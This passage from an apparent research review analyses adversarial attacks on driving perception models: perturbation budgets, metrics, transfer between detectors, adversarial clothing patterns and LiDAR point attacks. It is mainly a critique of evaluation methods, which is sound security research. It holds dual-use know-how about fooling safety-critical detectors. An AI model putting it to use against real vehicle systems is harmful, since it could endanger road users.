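Only EBAD uses ε as a strict limit on the finished image. CAA applies ε to each step of the search, so a nominal ε of 10 results in an average L∞ of 43.5. OSFD exceeds its ε of 5 by 2 levels, and in PhantomSponges ε influences the L2 norm instead.

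OSFD has the lowest L∞ in the benchmark, but its LPIPS is 0.19 in the paper's text (0.20 in the appendix), compared with 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues conclude from this that L∞ completely fails to model what people see.

The comparison is flawed, though, because OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues measured its L∞ before resizing them back but its L2 and LPIPS afterwards. If no value in an image of 500 × 375 pixels, a common size in VOC, changes by more than 7, the L2 norm can't exceed 5,250, but the reported average is 8,256. Some of the measured difference probably comes from the resizing, and so may some of the LPIPS. Measuring the LPIPS of clean images resized in the same way would show how much.

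Their conclusion still holds without OSFD. At ε = 10, CAA's L∞ is more than four times EBAD's, yet their LPIPS values are almost the same (0.13 and 0.11). CAA at ε = 30 has a slightly higher L∞ than EBAD at ε = 50 but only half its LPIPS. L2 tracks LPIPS more closely, as Winter and colleagues point out. It ranks the attacks in the table in the same order as LPIPS, except that CAA at ε = 30 and PhantomSponges swap places.

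Increasing the budget did little extra damage. The earlier EBAD result, an mAP of about 19 on YOLOv3, was for ε = 30. Raising ε from 10 to 50 made the image visibly worse but lowered the mAP by only about 4 points, from 22.0 to 18.1. On the same graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. ε doesn't measure this computing time, although a slower search may find a stronger perturbation within the same limit.

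### Converting one budget into another

Most models receive normalised images. For each colour channel, the software subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, so a limit of $\epsilon$ on the normalised values allows a change of $\sigma\epsilon$ in the original image. With $\sigma = 0.225$, a common value for images on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 applied after normalisation allows a change of only 0.225 × 8 = 1.8 levels out of 255. A paper that applies the limit this way and one that applies it to the raw pixels would both report "ε = 8/255", but the second allows changes more than four times as large.

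The same mistake can also remove the limit. Xie and colleagues don't state a unit for their ε of 5. If it refers to levels out of 255, it is slightly tighter than the usual limit of 8. If it was applied after normalisation with $\sigma = 0.225$, it would allow changes of up to 287 levels, more than the whole range of a pixel.

Converting L∞ into L2 requires the image size. If no colour value changes by more than ε, then

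$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of colour values. At 8/255, the largest possible L2 change is about 65 for a 1600 × 900 colour image, as in the earlier nuScenes example, but only 1.7 for an image of 32 × 32 pixels, a size common in research on image classification. An L2 budget of 1.7 on the larger image would allow an average change of about 0.2 levels per value if the attacker spread it evenly, or a single black pixel turned white. L2 limits from work on small images therefore mean something quite different on a car's camera.

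L2 values also depend on the pixel scale. Dividing the figures in the table by 255 converts them to the 0–1 scale, where EBAD at ε = 10 has an L2 of 16.6.

Some authors report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the perturbation grows:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared change. Because MSE is an average over pixels, PSNR doesn't depend on image size. If every value changes by 8 levels out of 255, PSNR is about 30 decibels. Smaller changes give a higher PSNR.

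### Camera-based 3D detection on nuScenes

The two main white-box studies of camera-based 3D detection date from 2023. Xie and colleagues tested 17 model configurations, and Zhu and colleagues tested seven, including two that combine cameras with LiDAR. Both studies used the nuScenes dataset and set L∞ limits on the perturbations, and both found that these models fail easily.

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, ten steps of PGD at ε = 1 lowered BEVFormer's mAP from 37.0 to 1.6. (Their text gives 6.3 for this attack, but their detailed results list that figure under one-step FGSM.) At ε = 4, none of the five camera-only models kept an mAP above 3. The two models with LiDAR kept higher mAPs when only the images were altered. At ε = 8, TransFusion fell from 67.2 to 28.3 and BEVFusion from 68.5 to 7.5.

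With FGSM, a larger budget sometimes did less damage. DETR3D, a camera-only model, scored 9.7 at ε = 2 and 12.3 at ε = 8. Zhu and colleagues explain that one long step can overshoot the region in which the model fails. PGD, which takes shorter steps, lowered the same model's scores to 0.8 and 0.3. Scores under a weak attack can therefore overstate a model's robustness, and a larger ε makes the test harder only if the attack can use the extra budget.

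Scores under attack are much higher in the study by Xie and colleagues than in the one by Zhu and colleagues. The two studies appear to share a BEVFormer model, judging by its parameter count and clean scores. Its mAP is 9.6 under Xie and colleagues' classification attack, with a nominal ε of 5, but 0.3 in Zhu and colleagues' study at ε = 4. For DETR3D, the figures are 8.0 and 0.4. Comparing the studies by ε alone would make the attack with the larger budget seem far weaker.

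Several differences in method could explain the gap. Xie and colleagues average their scores over runs of 1 to 50 small steps, and most of these runs have too few steps to reach the stated limit. Their classification attack also targets only the labels, whereas Zhu and colleagues maximise the detector's full training loss. To save computing time, Xie and colleagues run the attacks on a small subset of nuScenes, but they take the clean scores from the full validation set. If that subset is harder than the full set, part of the reported fall comes from the harder images rather than the attack. The published numbers don't show how much each difference contributes.

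The two papers also seem to disagree about models that build a bird's-eye-view map. Zhu and colleagues find these models more vulnerable to adversarial noise, while Xie and colleagues find them more robust to location attacks but no better against label attacks. Part of the disagreement arises because Xie and colleagues count DETR3D as a bird's-eye-view model and Zhu and colleagues don't. Which model is more robust can also depend on the attacker's objective. In the results of Xie and colleagues, BEVDepth, which both papers class as a bird's-eye-view model, scores 7.3 mAP under the label attack and 14.6 under the location attack, while FCOS3D, which works directly on single images, scores 8.6 and 5.2.

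Image size also complicates this comparison. The standard BEVDepth takes images of about 704 × 256 pixels and FCOS3D takes 1600 × 900, so at the same L∞ limit the largest possible L2 change is nearly three times as large for FCOS3D. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by retraining BEVDepth on images with twice the width and height. At ε = 1, its nuScenes detection score rose from 7.0 to 11.0, still well below the 19.1 of FCOS3D, so resolution explains at most some of the difference.

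A driving model also uses several cameras and often several moments in time, and ε doesn't limit how many of those images the attacker may alter. Xie and colleagues attacked a version of BEVDepth that uses the current frame and an earlier one, but they altered only the current frame. This version kept an average detection score of 21.4 across their pixel and patch attacks, compared with 14.9 for the single-frame version. For BEVFormer, they altered every frame. The larger BEVFormer then scored slightly lower with its memory of earlier frames (14.5) than without it (15.9), because errors from earlier frames carried over. A paper on such models needs to state the number of altered frames and cameras along with ε.

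A later study, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), also applied L∞ attacks to FCOS3D and PGD-Det, two of the single-image detectors that Xie and colleagues studied. (PGD-Det is unrelated to the PGD attack.) With more PGD steps, FCOS3D lost more of its score than PGD-Det. Xie and colleagues had also found PGD-Det more robust than FCOS3D on average, which they attributed to its better depth estimates. The agreement is reassuring, but it concerns two old detectors.

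### Segmentation of street scenes

A segmentation attack has to change the label at every pixel, and at the usual budget it mostly succeeds. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) introduces the EroSeg attack and tests it at ε = 8/255 on two common segmentation models, PSPNet and DeepLabV3. On VOC photographs, mean IoU fell below 3% within ten steps. The study also uses Cityscapes, where it attacks models already trained on adversarial examples.

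*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) attacks DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. It sets ε to 0.09 for FGSM to reach a PSNR of about 20. This ε is almost certainly a fraction of the full pixel range, equal to 23 levels out of 255, nearly three times the usual 8. Changing every value by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a PSNR of 20.9, whereas applying the same ε after normalisation with $\sigma = 0.225$ would give about 34.

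The PGD version in the same study uses a step size of 0.08 with the same limit of 0.09. One step covers almost the whole distance from the clean value to the limit, so the search can make only coarse adjustments, even in the longest run of 100 steps.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It reports each model's worst score across several attacks and includes ε and the number of steps in the measure's name, so that the budget is quoted with the result. The segmentation attacks use 20 steps. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, almost all the segmentation models fail completely, and the study calls this budget too strong to compare them. Under L2 attacks the models differ, and those that score better on unaltered images tend to be more robust. The main results are for ADE20K, a general collection of labelled scenes, but the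 study also covers Cityscapes and reports that performance is highly correlated across its datasets.

Camera-based 3D detection has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues report mAPs between 1.6 and 9.3 for the five camera-only models at ε = 1/255, and between 0.2 and 1.2 at ε = 8/255. Results at 8/255 alone would show that all five models fail, but little about how they compare.

### Whether a small norm means an invisible or realistic change

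Jayasundara and colleagues call their perturbation imperceptible, as papers that use ε = 8/255 often do. Measurements by Winter and colleagues roughly support this for a limit of that size. From examples, they judge that attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly visible and that those above 0.3 leave visible traces. They stress that this rule is only an observation and that a proper threshold would need further study. EBAD averages 0.11 at ε = 10 and 0.40 at ε = 30. LPIPS also varies considerably between images (CAA at ε = 30 has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13), so an attack that is invisible on average can be obvious in some images.

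Norms of this kind cannot guarantee that a change is invisible, because they ignore its pattern. Brightening every pixel of a grey image by 20 levels gives the same L∞ and L2 norms as raising a random half of the pixels by 20 and lowering the rest by 20. The first change looks like a slightly different exposure, while the second looks like heavy grain.

An attacker who can edit a self-driving car's camera feed also has little reason to keep the changes invisible by stopping at 8 levels, because nobody checks the feed frame by frame. The small limit makes more sense as a way to measure the model's sensitivity than as a description of what an attacker would do.

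An attacker on the road would need access to the car's data stream and, as Xie and colleagues point out, a way to alter the images in real time. Robustness to these perturbations is also a poor predictor of robustness to natural disturbances. Zhu and colleagues tested the same models with ordinary image faults such as noise and blur. BEVDepth had a higher mAP than FCOS3D under motion blur (19.8 against 7.4) but a lower one under PGD at ε = 1 (3.7 against 9.3). BEVFormer kept an mAP of 16.5 under moderately strong random noise, ten times what it kept under an adversarial change of at most one level. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* finds only a weak link between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural faults in segmentation models, and only for L2 attacks.

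The best argument for norm-bounded tests is that other researchers can repeat them. Winter and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their benchmark because printing, lighting and camera angle affect the outcome and no digital benchmark can standardise them. Anyone who has the clean and attacked images can check whether an attack stayed within an L∞ limit. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* adds that white-box attacks approximate the worst case for a model. They can reasonably be used that way if "worst case" means the worst that a particular search found within a particular limit. An 8-level limit excludes a uniform brightness change of 20 levels, which may be harmless, and almost any sticker or shadow, including dangerous ones.

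This defence works better for comparisons between models than for any single score. If researchers attack two detectors with the same code, images and range of budgets, and one detector's score collapses at a much smaller budget, the difference probably reflects the models. The range has to include budgets small enough that some models still work, which for the camera-based 3D detectors of 2023 meant about one level out of 255 or less.

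## Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Outsiders rarely have the car's own model, so they would more plausibly compute an attack on another one, such as a public detector. Transfer tests measure how much of the attack's effect carries over to the target model. Almost none or almost all of it can carry over, depending on both the source and target models.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell shows how much damage an attack computed on the row's model does to the column's model. The diagonal cells, where both are the same model, hold ordinary white-box results.

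Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, report such a matrix for driving images. They used six object detectors and five instance segmentation models (which also outline each object), all fine-tuned on BDD100K. They ran 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 against each model on 1,000 images, then tested every model on every set of attacked images. The table covers five of the eleven models and gives the fall in mAP as a percentage of the target's clean score.

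| Source model | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 99 | 92 | 92 | 47 | 55 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 64 | 65 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 71 | 75 | 100 | 35 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 39 | 41 | 49 | 95 | 66 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 18 | 20 | 32 | 30 | 87 |

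ResNet-50 and Swin-T are backbones, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. A head then turns the features into boxes, labels or outlines. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, while Swin-T is a transformer, which uses attention weights, as DETR does.

Attacks transfer well among the three ResNet-50 models, even though Mask R-CNN performs a different task from the other two. The perturbation made for RetinaNet damages the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN about as much as the one made for that detector. Attacks transferred between the two versions of Faster R-CNN, which have different backbones, cause falls of only 47% and 39%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the architecture.

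This is a reason for concern about driving systems that use one backbone for several tasks to save computing time. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate backbones may be safer. Their own models share only a design, since each task has its own network, but attacks would presumably transfer at least as well between tasks that share the backbone itself. ResNet-50 models often start training from the same pretrained weights, so the matrix can't show whether the common design or the common starting point causes the transfer.

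Transfer between two models also depends on which one the attack was built on, so a claim about it needs a figure for each direction. With a ResNet-50 backbone, attacks built on Faster R-CNN reduce Mask R-CNN's mAP by 92%, but attacks built on Mask R-CNN reduce Faster R-CNN's by only 71%. With Swin-T, attacks built on Faster R-CNN reduce Mask2Former's mAP by 66%, and attacks built on Mask2Former reduce Faster R-CNN's by 30%.

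### Keeping the source out of the average

Papers often reduce a row of the matrix to one average. If the average includes the diagonal, it mixes a white-box result into a transfer score. Write $M$ for the set of tested models, $S$ for the source or sources, and $T(S,m)$ for the damage to model $m$. The transfer average is then

$$\bar{T}(S) = \frac{1}{|M \setminus S|} \sum_{m \in M \setminus S} T(S,m)$$

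where $M \setminus S$ contains only the models that did not help to compute the attack. In the table above, Mask2Former's row averages 25% by this formula and 37% with the diagonal. RetinaNet's row averages 81% and 85%. The diagonal flatters the worst source most, because nearly every attack does well on its own model.

Mistakenly counting the source model in a transfer average can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers and tests many of them on 13 models, usually with one of the 13 as the source. Its averages cover all 13 models. By that measure, the one-step FGSM attack has a lower success rate (30.3%) than I-FGS²M, a later iterative variant (31.4%). Without the source model, FGSM has the higher rate, 28.7% compared with 25.7%.

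Including source models in the average inflates the transfer rate even more for an ensemble attack, which uses several source models at once. In the same review, the basic ensemble attack uses four of the 13 models as sources. Its success rate averages 66.8% across all 13 models, but 52.2% across the nine that were not sources.

### Ensembles and queries to the target

The usual way to attack several source models together is to add up their losses. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, minimise

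$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \, \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $N$ is the number of source models, $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from the output the attacker wants, and the positive weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Every model in this sum is a white-box model, however many there are.

The CAA attack from Winter and colleagues' benchmark changes the label of one object. To make the scene plausible to the detector, it also relabels other objects or adds phantom ones to match what often appears with the new label. To make a bird pass as a table, for example, it may add a phantom chair. The attack starts without these helper objects and adds them one at a time. After each round, it runs the image through the target model and stops if the returned labels and boxes show that the attack succeeded. Cai and colleagues call the target a black box and allow up to six queries. They use the outputs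 only to decide when to stop, not to estimate gradients.

Even so, this stopping rule can raise the success rate considerably, because the attacker gets several attempts and keeps the one that works. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, six attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Attempts on the same image aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller, but a success rate with six queries still can't be compared with the rate for a single image sent without feedback.

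EBAD uses the target's loss to adjust how much each source model contributes. Winter and colleagues count this as grey-box access. In their benchmark, they let EBAD query only one of its own source models, YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, and then tested the resulting images on detectors it had never queried.

CAA and EBAD can be compared fairly only on the five detectors other than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. At a nominal ε of 30, CAA lowers mAP by 44.8% on average across all seven detectors, and EBAD (with YOLOv3 as the queried model) lowers it by 39.1%. On the five other detectors, the averages are 25.2% for CAA and 25.3% for EBAD, so CAA's lead comes entirely from the two models whose gradients it used.

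### Two versions of YOLOv3

Source and target models with the same name can still differ enough to change an attack's results. Winter and colleagues ran the TOG attacks on two implementations of the YOLOv3 detector, one from TOG's own code and one from MMDetection, a widely used software library. TOG's general attack cut mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 on the TOG implementation, but only from 75.84 to 59.47 on the MMDetection one. The vanishing attack reduced mAP to 17.22 on TOG's implementation and 66.87 on MMDetection's, and the fabrication attack reduced it to 37.09 and 68.15.

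The two versions presumably have different weights and may also prepare images differently. The results don't show which difference matters, but they show that "black-box attack on YOLOv3" is an incomplete description without the implementation and the weights. Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main comparison because it transferred poorly.

### OSFD and the DINO detector

OSFD, which distorts a model's internal features, transfers far better than the other attacks in the benchmark. The figures are again percentage drops in mAP, this time on the VOC2007 photographs.

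| Source model | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | FCOS | DETR | YOLOX | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 85.5 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 70.4 | 95.7 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 70.2 | 15.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 67.3 | 89.8 | 99.4 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 76.1 | 40.2 |

Apart from DINO, only one cell is below 70%. The attack crafted on Faster R-CNN does slightly more damage to FCOS than to Faster R-CNN itself. Both models, like DETR, have a ResNet-50 backbone, so this fits the pattern on BDD100K.

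Winter and colleagues say that DINO limits the fall in mAP to 27.3%, but this is true only when YOLOv3 is the source model. With Mask R-CNN as the source, the fall is 40.2%. The Mask R-CNN in this benchmark has a Swin-T backbone and DINO has Swin-L, a larger model of the same type, so the most effective source for attacking DINO is the one most similar to it. Winter and colleagues also say that OSFD reduces the mAP of every convolutional detector by more than 84%, which again holds only with YOLOv3 as the source.

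They conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors. The table supports this for DINO but hardly for transformers in general. DETR, which puts a transformer on top of its convolutional backbone, loses about 90% of its clean score to attacks from every source model. Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a transformer, loses 85.5% and 77.6% to attacks from the two convolutional source models. DINO also has the largest backbone and the highest clean score of the seven detectors, and one model isn't enough to tell which of these properties protects it.

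Which source model looks best also depends on the targets. FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO never served as sources, so the three source models can be compared fairly on them. Across these four targets, Mask R-CNN (73.7%) and YOLOv3 (73.4%) have nearly the same average, and Faster R-CNN averages 68.9%. Without DINO, YOLOv3 is highest at 88.8% and Mask R-CNN is lowest at 84.9%. On FCOS and DETR alone, Faster R-CNN is the best of the three.

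### Patterned clothing and roadside cameras

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) study transfer in *AdvSerial*, using patterns printed on clothing to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted above the road. They computed patterns on three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR (a later version of DETR), and tested each pattern on the other detectors.

Transfer was again strongest within a family, with the YOLOv5 pattern succeeding 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2. From the YOLO models to Faster R-CNN, success ranged from 3.81% to 29.90%. Transfer was also stronger from Deformable DETR to the YOLO models, at about 74%, than in the other direction, where success ranged from 16.19% to 61.90%. Testing only patterns from YOLO models would have shown much weaker transfer between these two kinds of detector.

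Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the matrix. In a comparison with earlier attacks, a pattern computed on YOLOv2 succeeds against Faster R-CNN in 76.62% to 79.24% of cases at IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas no YOLO pattern in the matrix reaches 30% against Faster R-CNN. Different images or garments might explain the gap. Without an explanation, neither result is reliable enough to quote as the transfer rate from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN.

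As a control, the comparison includes plain white, plain grey and random-noise clothing, which scores about 5% to 6% against Faster R-CNN at the usual thresholds because the detector misses some people anyway. A transfer rate of 3.81% is therefore no evidence of transfer. The same caution applies to classifier results. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, most attacks score between 39% and 45% on an adversarially trained model, whether they are strong or weak against other models. Much of that score is probably the model's ordinary error rate, since the formula counts every misclassified image.

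One attack's lead over another can also disappear on a newer target. With YOLOv2 as the source model, the AdvSerial pattern lowers recall on YOLOv8n to 63.81%, compared with 82.86% for AdvReal, the next best. On YOLOv12n, recall is 92.38% with AdvSerial and 92.57% with AdvReal. Huang and colleagues used the published versions of the rival patterns but trained their own on backgrounds from the same collection of roadside footage as the test images, which may explain some of AdvSerial's lead on the older models.

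They also tested the patterns on Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines images from several cameras over time, using nuScenes data. The success rate was 65.84%, compared with 36.01% when there was no attack. They argue that earlier patterns transfer poorly to this detector, and two of them scored almost exactly the no-attack rate. However, AdvTshirt, one of the oldest patterns in the comparison, reached 64.61%.

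### What a common protocol can fix

The classifier review shows how much of this variation a common protocol can remove. Wang and colleagues test every attack on the same 1,000 images with an L∞ limit of 16/255, and run untargeted attacks for ten steps of 1.6/255. They generate most attacks on the same ResNet-50 classifier, and success always means a wrong label. Under these conditions, several attacks presented as improvements did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons that leave out strong older methods.

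Detector studies could adopt most of this directly: a fixed source, fixed images, a fixed number of steps and a set of older attacks to beat. Other parts don't transfer. A classifier fails when its label is wrong, but judging a detector's output also requires a rule for boxes. The review resizes all images to 224 × 224 pixels, while detectors expect different sizes, and resizing can destroy a perturbation, as it did for AFOG. Not every detector can serve as the source, either. PhantomSponges works only from a YOLO model, and Winter and colleagues mention another attack, R-AP, that needs a component most one-stage detectors lack. The same nominal ε also doesn't give detection attacks the same budget, as the measured perturbations showed.

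Taking more steps can make an attack more successful on the source model but less successful on others. In the review, one-step FGSM fools its source 49.2% of the time and the other twelve models 28.7% of the time. The ten-step version, I-FGSM, reaches 99.6% on the source but 21.7% on the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the longer search exploits quirks of the source that other models don't share. An author who chose between the two by white-box score would pick the one that transfers worse. Stopping as soon as the source fails has a different drawback, because the perturbation is then just strong enough to fool that one model.

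Once the white-box score has little room left to fall, raising the budget mainly affects transfer. When Winter and colleagues raised CAA's ε from 10 to 30, the drop in mAP grew from 89.0% to 95.7% on Faster R-CNN, one of its source models, but more than doubled on DETR, from 23.9% to 54.7%. EBAD's drop on DETR was 53.9%, so CAA would rank far behind it at the lower setting and slightly ahead at the higher one.

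Chen and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε for attacks computed on the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN and also tested the attacks on Mask R-CNN. At 4/255, mAP fell by 38% for Faster R-CNN and 32% for Mask R-CNN. The drops were 86% and 69% at 8/255, and 99% and 92% at 16/255. Transfer looks nearly complete at the largest budget partly because Faster R-CNN's mAP can't fall much further. Reporting results at several budgets would make this visible.

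### Low transfer and robust targets

A detector that withstands attacks computed on other models may be robust, or those models may be poor sources of attacks. The two versions of YOLOv3 are a clear example of poor sources. The MMDetection version kept an mAP of 59.47 under TOG's general attack, but only 6.6 under OSFD computed on that same version.

The BDD100K matrix similarly shows that weak transfer to a transformer does not mean the model is robust. The Swin-T version of Faster R-CNN lost 35% of its mAP to the attack made on Mask R-CNN and 30% to the one made on Mask2Former, but 95% to the attack made on itself. In another test, Chen and colleagues attacked a segmentation model and left a separate detector with 18.2 of its 29.8 mAP. When they attacked both models together, the detector kept 0.12 and the segmentation model 0.37. The detector's architecture gave it little protection, and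 it did better in the first test because that attack did not target it.

Using more source models can raise an attack's success rate without any access to the target. In the classifier review, MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next, fools the Swin transformer 28.1% of the time when ResNet-50 is the only source. The basic ensemble attack, which has the same budget and adds three more convolutional sources, reaches 65.3%, even though none of its four sources is a transformer.

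Winter and colleagues never used DINO as a source model, and they note that most attack code relies on older software that doesn't include such detectors. DINO's column therefore has no white-box result. They acknowledge that this may partly explain why DINO and YOLOX look more robust than the rest. If a white-box attack also failed, that would be much better evidence of robustness, though still limited by the strength of that attack.

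For a claim about security, the relevant figure is the largest fall from any plausible source rather than the average over whichever sources were convenient, because the attacker chooses the source and there are few popular public backbones. For DINO, the largest fall so far is 40.2%, from a model with a smaller backbone of the same type. A car maker could still reasonably be reassured by a model that resists attacks from many different detectors, because an attacker with no better source would need more effort or luck to break it.

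## Altered LiDAR scans

A pixel norm can compare two images value by value because they share the same grid. A LiDAR scan is a list of points in no fixed order, each with three coordinates in metres and usually the strength of the returned pulse. If an attacker deletes 50 points and adds 30, the two scans have different lengths, so one can't be subtracted from the other to get $\delta$. A limit on how much the coordinates change also allows scans that no scanner could record. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a LiDAR fires pulses at predetermined angles and calculates distance from their return time. An attack that moves a point sideways can therefore put it where the sensor never fired a beam.

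Some segmentation models project the scan onto a grid with one row per laser beam, which researchers can attack like an image. *LiDAR-SHIELD* tests such attacks, and it uses ε in four ways. In the grid attacks, ε ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 under L∞ and from 3 to 9 under L2. In the detection tests, it is a distance, in centimetres for moved points and in metres for added ones.

The paper's strongest white-box attack reduced mean IoU from 64.7 to 34.7, as mentioned earlier. The black-box Square Attack, which tries random square changes, reduced it to 19.5 with an L∞ limit of 0.3. At the same limit, the white-box PGD attack reduced it only to 38.3. An attacker who knows the model can do anything an outsider can, so PGD must have missed much stronger perturbations. Its step size may be the reason, because with 40 steps of ε/40, a value reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction.

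### Budgets for moved, added and removed points

For moved points, the usual budget limits how far each one may go:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every point } i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the displacement of point $i$ in space. Every point may move at once, just as every pixel may change under an L∞ limit. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, PointPillars, an older LiDAR detector, kept 33.0% of its clean mAP on KITTI when points moved by up to 5 cm, and 10.6% when they moved by up to 10 cm.

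When an attack removes or adds points, the budget is the number of points or their share of the scan. The same study removes 0.5% to 1.5% of a scan, or adds 300 points. In a scan of 100,000 points, removing 1.5% means removing 1,500 points, which could completely erase several distant cars because the attack picks the most influential points. Added points also need a limit on where they may go, and a looser limit doesn't always make the attack stronger. SECOND, another older detector, kept 65.3% of its mAP when added points could shift by up to 0.5 m from their starting positions, but 71.1% when they could shift by up to 0.7 m.

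Chamfer distance puts all three kinds of change on one scale. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, define it for a clean set of points $P$ and an altered set $P'$ as

$$D_C(P,P') = \max\left\{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{p' \in P'}\|p-p'\|_2,\;\; \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p' \in P'}\min_{p \in P}\|p'-p\|_2\right\}$$

The Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point in one set to the nearest point in the other, and does this in both directions. Suppose a pedestrian consists of 100 points and an attacker adds one point a metre from the nearest of them. The average from the original points to the altered set is 0 and the average in the other direction is 1/101 of a metre, so the Chamfer distance is about 1 cm. Moving all 100 points by 1 cm gives a similar value. The Hausdorff distance, which takes the largest of the nearest-point distances instead of the average, is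 1 m in the first case and 1 cm in the second.

The Chamfer distance also depends on whether it is averaged over one object or a whole scan. The single added point would produce a distance of only 0.01 mm over a whole scan of 100,000 points. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari measure each object separately, while *LiDAR-SHIELD* compares whole scans. The values in *LiDAR-SHIELD* also roughly triple, from 0.0040 to 0.0125, when the displacement limit doubles from 5 to 10 cm, which suggests that it squares the distances. If so, the two papers' figures have different units.

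Chamfer distance also does not predict how much an attack reduces detection accuracy. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, adding 300 points left the SECOND detector with 71.7% of its mAP on KITTI, and removing 1% of the points left it with 74.2%, even though the Chamfer distance was about eight times as large for the removal.

### Four detectors and five attacks

The broadest recent comparison is *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, by Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues. They test two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. PointPillars and PillarNeSt sort the points into vertical columns called pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D sort them into small boxes called voxels. On clean scans, mAP ranges from 35.9 for PointPillars to 70.5 for FocalFormer3D on nuScenes, and from 58.4 to 71.9 for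 the same two detectors on Waymo.

Three of the five attacks come from one white-box method that lowers the detector's confidence by moving, adding or removing points. A fourth white-box attack suppresses the internal features that contribute most to detection. LiDAttack, the only black-box attack, uses a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most successful changes. The table gives the percentage fall in average precision on nuScenes, first for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together.

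| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Features | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 85.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 81.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 38.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 / 23.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

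For cars, the ranking of the four detectors reverses when the attack moves points instead of adding them. Chandorkar and colleagues explain that voxel detectors depend on fine geometric detail, which small shifts destroy, whereas pillar detectors are coarser and so more sensitive to extra points. They expected such differences and, to be fair to every detector, chose the attacks so that each detector would face at least one that suited its weaknesses. Any average over the five attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks they chose.

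The paper concludes that pillar detectors are more robust than voxel detectors. The table supports this for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, where the pillar detectors lose 21% and 31% on average over the five attacks and the voxel detectors lose about 36% each. The table doesn't support it for cars, where PointPillars has the largest average loss (26%) and the largest single loss, while PillarNeSt, also a pillar detector, has the smallest worst-case loss.

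The table's columns can't be compared with each other in the same way. Chandorkar and colleagues give the budgets in an appendix, separately from the results, and centimetres of movement can't be converted into numbers of added points. CenterPoint's losses of 65.5% and 3.9% therefore don't show that moving points is generally the more dangerous attack.

On Waymo, moving the LiDAR points cut the average precision for cars by 91.0% for CenterPoint, 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars. The detectors rank in the same order as on nuScenes, but the gap between voxel-based and pillar-based detectors is much wider. The authors suspect that Waymo's denser scans offer more detail to manipulate, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

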